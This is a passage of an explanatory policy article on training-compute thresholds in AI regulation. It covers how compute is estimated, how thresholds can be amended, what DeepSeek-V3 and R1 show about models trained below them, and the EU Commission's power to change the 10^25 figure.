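# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: how the number can be changed and what could replace it

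## What a training-compute threshold is and how a law can change it

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model above which a law gives the model's developer extra duties, such as notifying an authority or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, sets it at 10^26, ten times as many.

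The United States set the first threshold of this kind in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service. At that rate, the largest models would pass a threshold set at ten times their compute in about a year and a half. The drafters of these laws expected growth of this kind and included ways to change the threshold.

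### Operations, totals and speeds

A developer trains a model by feeding it a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, so that its predictions improve. The work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

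A training-compute threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, whereas chip makers advertise the number of operations a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's figure to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024, Centre for the Governance of AI) gives the arithmetic for one common chip, the Nvidia A100. It performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 would take some 53,000 of these chips for a week or about 1,000 for a year, and a training-compute threshold treats the two cases the same. Some rules do use speed. Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain capacity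 per second to report it, whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer someone. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10^23 operations for training and 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. But a popular model runs so many times that its lifetime inference compute can exceed its training compute by orders of magnitude, and none of that inference compute counts towards a training-compute threshold.

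There is some dispute over which operations count. Developers usually start with pre-training, one very large run on broad data, and then do post-training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total (up to 14 per cent in the largest case they knew, leaving aside one small robotics model). A recital of the AI Act, however, mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as part of the total. Erben and colleagues would count every operation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments or synthetic data that a developer could reuse elsewhere. The argument from small percentages is now weaker, because the same study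 puts the post-training share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Even a developer with full records arrives at an approximation. One method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs roughly two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which makes the multiplier six. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

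Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Erben and colleagues obtain a total of 3.8 × 10^25, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The formula omits attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of the training on passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes attention at both lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6 per cent. On either figure, the model's training compute is roughly four times the EU threshold and about two-fifths of California's.

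The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For language models it usually lies between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another's results. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and at 20 per cent about 134 days. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can therefore misjudge the total compute by a factor of two.

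Earlier research cited by Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when the researcher has to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size would make no legal difference for Llama 3.1 405B, since half of 3.8 × 10^25 is still above the EU threshold and double is still below California's. For a model with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25, it could determine whether the EU presumption applies.

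The study favors the machine-based method for regulators because it works for any training technique and does not require the developer to reveal the model's architecture or the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely. But a developer can apply the parameter formula before training starts, and the formula can assign operations to a particular training technique, which a log of chip usage cannot do when several processes share the same chips. The study recommends requiring both figures from each company so that a regulator can investigate large discrepancies.

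### Selecting models for scrutiny

The number of operations used to train a model is only indirectly linked to the danger it poses. Heim and Koessler break this link into three correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, in fairly regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks, although some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has got worse with scale. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to criminals and more people come to rely on it. The amount of harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with failures. Each correlation is loose, and the combined link between compute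 and risk is looser still. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

It defends thresholds on the view that an inexpensive and imprecise measure should trigger only duties that are fairly inexpensive and that the developer can later drop. Expensive or lasting duties should wait for a better measure. On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, perhaps with some precautionary security in the meantime. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same position and describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

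Other areas of law already use filters of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform dangerous. Heim and Koessler also argue that most AI rules should have no compute threshold. Discrimination by hiring software and copyright infringement can come from models of any size.

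The filter argument justifies catching harmless models better than it justifies missing dangerous ones. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for tests that correct the mistake, but if it misses a dangerous one, no tests are required and no later step corrects the mistake. Specialised biology models could be missed this way because, according to Heim and Koessler, they generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 dealt with them by setting a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Rising algorithmic efficiency creates the same problem for general-purpose models, because each operation yields more capability. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold.

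The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in 2024, questioning whether training compute is a usable proxy for risk at all and suggesting that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited function that thresholds serve. That seems a fair answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss some.

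### Four tests for a measure

Any measure that replaced training compute would have to do the same selecting, so the properties that recommend compute can also serve as tests for its rivals. Heim and Koessler list six. Training compute tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is known before development and deployment, is open to outside verification, and rises with the developer's costs. The list in Pistillo and colleagues is nearly identical, with the addition that nobody can train a model without compute. Four tests come out of these lists:

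- Does the measure track risk, so that models above the line really are more dangerous on average than models below it?
- Is it known early, ideally before training and at the latest before release?
- Is it simple to determine, so that a company and a regulator would arrive at the same answer?
- Can outsiders check it without relying on the company's word?

Resistance to circumvention does not need a separate test. If a company can lower its figure while its model stays just as capable, the measure no longer tracks risk, and if the company can misreport the figure, outsiders cannot check it. Cost is a different matter because it affects who can afford to comply, and a law can address that directly by taking company size into account.

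Training compute can be estimated early. Large runs need planning and money, and Erben and colleagues think developers typically know some weeks before the main run that a model will exceed the threshold. However, there is no model to test at that stage, so an early notice contains little about risk. Compute is also simple to calculate because it takes only one multiplication, although there was still no standard method when their study appeared, and the dispute about post-training affects the result.

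Outsiders can check a developer's compute figure only in some cases. Cloud companies record chip-hours to bill their customers, and could confirm the figure without seeing the model. A developer that uses its own data centre has no cloud company to do this. Undeclared training runs are even harder to check, and comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements, according to the study. Compute does worst as a measure of risk, for the reasons already given. Heim and Koessler judge capability evaluations to be more closely tied to risk but worse on the other three tests, which is essentially why they want to use both, with compute applied first.

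### Routes for changing the number

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. The number has to fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability, because developers can reach that level with less compute. It has to rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models at any given time.

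Regulators may have other reasons to raise the threshold. Testing may show that models of a given size are harmless, or society may learn to cope with them. Regulators also have staff for only a limited number of assessments. And compute is getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, while the compute that a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But an official who wanted the threshold to track a constant level of ability could respond to the same trends by lowering it. A power to change the threshold therefore gives officials little guidance unless the law also makes clear what the threshold is for.

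The possible procedures, or amendment routes, differ mainly in who has the last word.

| Route | Who decides | How the number changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The legislature | It passes an amending law | Open to any legislature |
| Recommendation to the legislature | The legislature, on official advice | An agency reports, and the legislature may act on the report | California's SB 53 |
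| Agency regulation or decree | An agency, a minister or the government | It issues a new rule under a power already granted | South Korea |
| Delegated act | The European Commission | It adopts the change unless Parliament or Council objects | EU AI Act |
| Self-adjusting formula | Nobody at the time of the change; the drafters chose the rule | The number follows an index or the largest known training run | Researchers' proposals |

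Broadly, the faster routes for changing a threshold are less predictable and less subject to democratic control. When a legislature has to vote, elected members are accountable for the number and companies get early notice of a change. But legislation is slow, and the largest training runs can easily grow tenfold while a bill takes two years to pass. A recommendation gives the legislature expert advice but doesn't replace its vote, so the legislature can ignore it.

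An agency can change the number faster than a legislature can, but the number may then change after a company has planned a training run and before it releases the model. Voters also have less influence over the people who decide. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before the rule takes effect. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. They add that Congress would have to grant this power clearly, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The EU's delegated act is a compromise in which the Commission drafts the change and the elected Parliament and the member states' governments can stop it.

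Once in force, a formula changes the threshold without any further decision. It could be the most predictable route, but that depends on the formula. One version, mentioned by Heim and Koessler and by Erben and colleagues, would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. A developer could not work out next year's threshold from the rule alone, because it would depend on a competitor's plans. Its model might also drop out of regulation because another developer had trained a bigger one. Tying the threshold to the general trend of large runs, as the EU study also proposes, would reduce both problems.

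A law could also index the threshold to algorithmic efficiency, much as governments index pensions to inflation, by referring to 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency". Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate such an index. Neither kind of formula reflects new evidence about which models are dangerous, so Heim and Koessler would let regulators change the threshold even if it also adjusts automatically.

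How quickly a threshold changes also depends on whether anyone has to review it. An agency may have the power to amend a threshold for years and never consider using it. Heim and Koessler want a review at least every couple of months, and Erben and colleagues want one twice a year. There is little evidence for either interval, but there is some evidence that setting one helps. In a survey of United States federal agencies that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

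## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: capable models trained below the legal thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. Both scored close to leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek appears to have trained each with roughly a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek published enough detail for others to estimate this figure, which few of its competitors do. V3 and R1 are therefore a good test of how closely training compute tracks ability.

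### Counting the operations

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the EU threshold, a thirtieth of California's, and a little under a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation uses only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold, but most of those operations never took place.

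DeepSeek's reported chip hours are consistent with the formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days on its cluster of 2,048. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip had to average about 343 trillion per second. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but about the same peak for this kind of arithmetic, close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation was then about 35 per cent, well within the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high, so one could also put utilisation as low as 17 per cent. A total of 10^25 would have required each chip to average slightly more than 10^15 operations per second, which is above the 16-bit peak and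 more than half of the 8-bit peak. However, DeepSeek supplied both the chip hours and the figures used in the formula, so their agreement can't rule out something missing from the records.

Later training stages added little compute. DeepSeek spent 119,000 GPU-hours extending the length of text that V3 can handle and 5,000 on post-training, which brings the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations if the chips worked at the same rate as in pre-training. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers pre-training and these later stages, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, but excludes earlier research and trial runs.

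The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another 147,000 hours for R1. Of these, 101,000 went to an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to preparing training examples. The total is about 5 per cent of V3's hours, far less than the 20 per cent post-training share that Erben and colleagues gave for R1. Hours are only a rough guide to operations here, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, and chips usually run at lower utilisation during that work. But even if all these hours are counted at V3's pre-training rate, R1's total is only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

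### Results at release

Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful comparison because Meta published its compute. DeepSeek tested the base versions of V3 and Llama, before post-training, under the same settings. V3 scored 61.6 per cent to Llama's 49.0 on MATH, which consists of competition problems; 65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks; and 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Llama did better on a few tests, including one of reading comprehension.

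Llama was also very slightly better at predicting unseen text, with an error of 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. This is close to the quantity that scaling laws describe. The extra compute may therefore have produced roughly the small improvement in prediction that those laws predict, while the next of Heim and Koessler's correlations, between lower loss and practical ability, did not hold. One small difference is weak evidence for this, especially as DeepSeek used a larger share of Chinese text in training. Still, it suggests that a scaling law can hold while a compute threshold ranks two models in the wrong order.

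The table shows the finished models, with scores in per cent. DeepSeek ran most of the tests, but it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | Unpublished | 3.4 × 10^24 | Unpublished | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
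| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 17.1 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and software but fell well behind it in factual recall. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so we can't determine from this comparison whether o1 needed more, or how much more. R1 still shows that a developer could reach the level of a leading commercial model while staying below the EU threshold.

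DeepSeek had an interest in good scores, and it acknowledges that its training data may have included reworded questions from older tests that its filters missed. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, provides some outside evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

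### Where the savings came from

Much of the difference from Llama comes from V3's architecture, which uses less than a tenth as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent, although the MMLU score fell by about a point. A new method for spreading work evenly among the experts raised HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3 per cent in a similar trial. The 8-bit arithmetic made each operation faster and cheaper but did not reduce the number of operations, so it helps to explain the low training cost but not the low FLOP count.

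Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, also contributed. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used solutions written by an internal version of R1. It tested the effect on an older model, V2.5, whose score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent, while its average answer roughly doubled in length. Some distillation may also have happened by accident. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into V3's pre-training but found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Distillation is hard to account for in a compute threshold, because the student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. The AI Act's recital includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a developer can hardly count the compute behind text it found on the web.

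R1 shows how much a developer can add to an existing base. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers and had it produce 16 attempts at each. A program marked the attempts, and the training method compared each mark with those of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This training took less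 than 4 per cent of the chip hours used for V3's pre-training. Part of the gain came from much longer reasoning before each answer, which uses compute at run time.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that would be equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and that whole range is above the EU threshold. Yet counting R1's post-training hours barely changes its total, so a compute threshold misses most of this gain whether or not the law counts post-training.

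### How quickly training gets cheaper

DeepSeek's savings are part of a longer trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others had put the figure at about threefold.

Any such estimate needs a measure of ability that works across several years, and most tests become too easy long before that. The 2025 study therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. It assumed that each model has a single level of ability and each test a single level of difficulty, and found the values that best fitted the results. It then related ability to compute:

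ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and found an average *k* of 0.168 across three generations of Llama. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

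The estimate is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama imply falls of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central figure to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The method also assumes that savings are the same at every scale, but they might be greater for larger training runs.

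Even so, V3 is an outlier. It appeared about five months after Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth of the compute, and did better on most tests. Over five months, the compute needed for the same ability should have fallen by a factor of 2.1 if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or by a factor of about 5 if it improved fiftyfold. Meta may have chosen a compute-intensive design, and a single pair of models is poor evidence about a trend. But a regulator has to deal with individual models, and an individual model can be several times more efficient than the average for its date.

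### One number pulled in two directions

A threshold could be meant to cover a constant level of ability or only the leading models. The table uses these rates to show how far the resulting numbers would diverge, starting from 10^25 and assuming that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year.

| Years after the start | Constant ability, 3× a year | Constant ability, 6× a year | Constant ability, 20× a year | Leading models only |
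|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

With sixfold progress, the two aims require thresholds that are 24 times apart after one year and 576 times apart after two, so no single threshold would serve both. If officials leave the threshold unchanged, it will gradually serve both aims less well, missing more of the models at the original level of ability and catching more that are no longer near the frontier.

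Lowering the threshold to 1.7 × 10^24 would have covered both V3 and R1, but repeating that sixfold cut every year would soon become hard to sustain. After three years, the threshold would be below the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, a model at that threshold would cost about $32,000 to train, and less if compute prices fell. A threshold that low would cover university groups and small firms, so it would no longer filter out many developers.

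Leaving a threshold unchanged also creates a problem, because the number of models above it is expected to grow faster each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues advise against trying to make the threshold follow a fixed level of ability, because algorithmic progress makes that steadily harder. They therefore propose raising the EU threshold to cover only the leading models. This gives the threshold a clear purpose, but models as capable as those regulated today will later fall below it.

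That drawback is acceptable if society adapts to each level of ability before it becomes cheap, or if testing shows that level is harmless. It is much less acceptable for an ability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, which would be just as dangerous in the hundredth model to have it as in the first.

### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds some months before V3 appeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her paper as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The 2026 paper gives reasons that closely match the DeepSeek case: distillation and the reuse of existing models produce similar ability with less compute, and fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used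 in pre-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that longer reasoning at run time can also lift a model trained below a threshold to the level of those above it.

The evidence from 2025 supports a weaker version of her claim. Ho and colleagues find that ability still rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer who uses the same methods and ten times the compute can expect a better model. But compute is a poor way to rank models from different developers or dates. On the study's central estimates, ten times more compute, the difference between the EU and California thresholds, raises ability about as much as 16 months of algorithmic progress. Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, and they point to synthetic data, reasoning at run time and frequent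 updates to existing models. Neither study measures danger. Ho and colleagues' tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so even a strong correlation between compute and test scores would not establish a link to risk.

Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds as a first filter, expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, offers a more specific defence based on abilities that no model has yet, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. These will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which had so far been the ones trained with the most compute. The article therefore proposes using compute to choose which models to test, and raising the threshold if a whole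 generation of models proves safe. It argues that without such a filter, every new model would need expensive testing, which start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

V3 and R1 weaken this defence less than they might seem to, because neither was the first model at its level. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before V3, and o1 came before R1, so a regulator looking for new abilities would have found them first in the American models, provided those models were above the threshold. But the regulator would have had little time to act. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later with its parameters free to download. DeepSeek warns in its own paper that users can get around R1's safeguards, that the model's reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable, and that others could fine-tune the safeguards away. Finding a dangerous ability in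 the leading model helps only if somebody can act on the finding before the ability spreads to models below the threshold.

OpenAI's own models pose a more direct problem, because the defence assumes that the leading model is also among the largest in compute. The research group Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has published neither total. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about as large as a year of progress among leading models. The average Llama slope implies that closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scores slightly above GPT-4.5. If Epoch is right, a threshold set between the two models' totals would have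 covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

A low enough threshold avoids this mistake because it can cover both. That is a reason to set the threshold well below the compute used in the largest training runs, but doing so conflicts with the aim of regulating only a handful of models. Transformer's article suggests an alternative taken from versions of SB 1047, which it calls "a bit of a fudge": the law could also cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Applying such a clause requires testing models below the threshold, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

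## The EU AI Act: a number the Commission may change

The EU AI Act already has a clause like the one in SB 1047 that extended the law to models of similar ability. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add models below that number if their abilities or impact are comparable. It can also change the number without a new law. It has had this power since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but as of 27 July 2026 the number was still 10^25.

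### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's edition of *Article 51*, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. Point (a) of Article 51(1) covers models with "high impact capabilities", as measured with benchmarks and other technical tools. Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates because their capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold in Article 51(2) applies to point (a). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, so the technical tools are unnecessary in most cases.

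*Recital 111* (European Commission edition), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the leading models improve, a model that met this standard in 2024 might not meet it in 2026, even if the model had not changed. The compute threshold, however, is fixed at 10^25, so as training runs grow, more models pass it while remaining well behind the leaders, and the presumption that they have high-impact capabilities is increasingly wrong.

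On this reading, the threshold exists to cover the leading models and ought to rise with the largest training runs. In the recital, however, the legislators described 10^25 as an "initial threshold" and gave better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to adjust it. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the number because it makes larger runs affordable. Leading developers also use better algorithms, so under a relative definition these justify a lower number only when other developers become more efficient than the leaders, as DeepSeek seems to have done with V3.

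Because the definition is relative, it can stop covering a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, once that ability becomes common. Point (b) may not solve this, since the Commission has to find an equivalence there too. Under the recital, the comparison is with models "captured by the set threshold", so raising the number would probably make designation harder as well.

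To designate a model, the Commission makes an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business users and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission can also amend these criteria by delegated act. This approach lets it consider factors that a compute threshold leaves out, such as a small model's unusual autonomy or very large number of users. But unlike with the 10^25 threshold, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and nobody knows the number of users before release.

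### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in point (a), or of learning that it will. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they start a large pre-training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

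Erben and colleagues studied when a company knows how large its model will be. Three to twelve months before training, it has only a rough idea. Small-scale experiments, usually two to six weeks before training, give a better estimate, and the company becomes confident when it commits the chips. The study's chapters give different timings for that last step, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training. The study recommends a brief notification at that stage, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

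The extra duties apply once the model meets the condition. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. Providers of openly licensed models lose their exemption from some of the Act's ordinary documentation requirements when a model enters the class.

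A provider can contest the classification by arguing, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the Commission, evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones can rebut the presumption, but safety measures generally can't, because they reduce a risk that the model still poses. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end if it accepts them.

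This is difficult for a provider that gives notice before training, because it has no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare its planned design with existing models. The Commission may also consider evidence it receives after the notice.

The longer the threshold stays at 10^25, the easier rebuttal should become, because models are compared with the leading ones, which keep improving. A company with a model at 2 × 10^25 whose results are two years behind the leaders would have a good argument. Rebuttals could therefore partly correct an outdated threshold. But each one requires evidence from the provider and a decision from the Commission, and the Act intends them for exceptional cases. If most models above the threshold were well behind the leaders, most providers could claim to be exceptions.

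The threshold largely determines who has to act first and who has to supply the evidence. Below it, the Commission has to do both. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, but providers don't have to notify it of models below 10^25, so officials first have to notice a model and find out what it can do. A model like DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.4 × 10^24, would enter the class only by designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

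### A duty to update, without a date

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the word "shall" supports that reading. But Article 51(3) sets no deadline, review interval or test for when a change is necessary. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year but has no comparable duty for the compute threshold, even though the largest training runs probably change faster than the uses of AI in schools or police work.

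The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators of capability. It could keep the 10^25 threshold and specify test results that also count as evidence of high-impact capabilities. The wording gives less support for removing the compute threshold altogether, because it refers to amending thresholds and supplementing benchmarks.

Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, but the procedure doesn't let them rewrite the number. Either can also extend the period by another three months, and the act can enter into force early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

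This is fast compared with ordinary legislation. If compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows by 40 to 50 per cent during a three-month objection period and roughly doubles during a six-month one. A new number would be slightly out of date when it took effect, but the Commission could allow for that by setting it a little higher. Drafting and consultation take more time, and Article 97 limits neither.

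Parliament and the Council also control the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless one of them opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can revoke it at any time, but any change already made to the threshold would stay in force. The Commission has to report on the delegation nine months before each period ends, so the first report is due around the end of October 2028. Articles 51 and 97 set no earlier date by which it must explain leaving the threshold unchanged.

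### Numbers that the Commission set by guidance

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, so a small company cannot easily tell whether its model qualifies.

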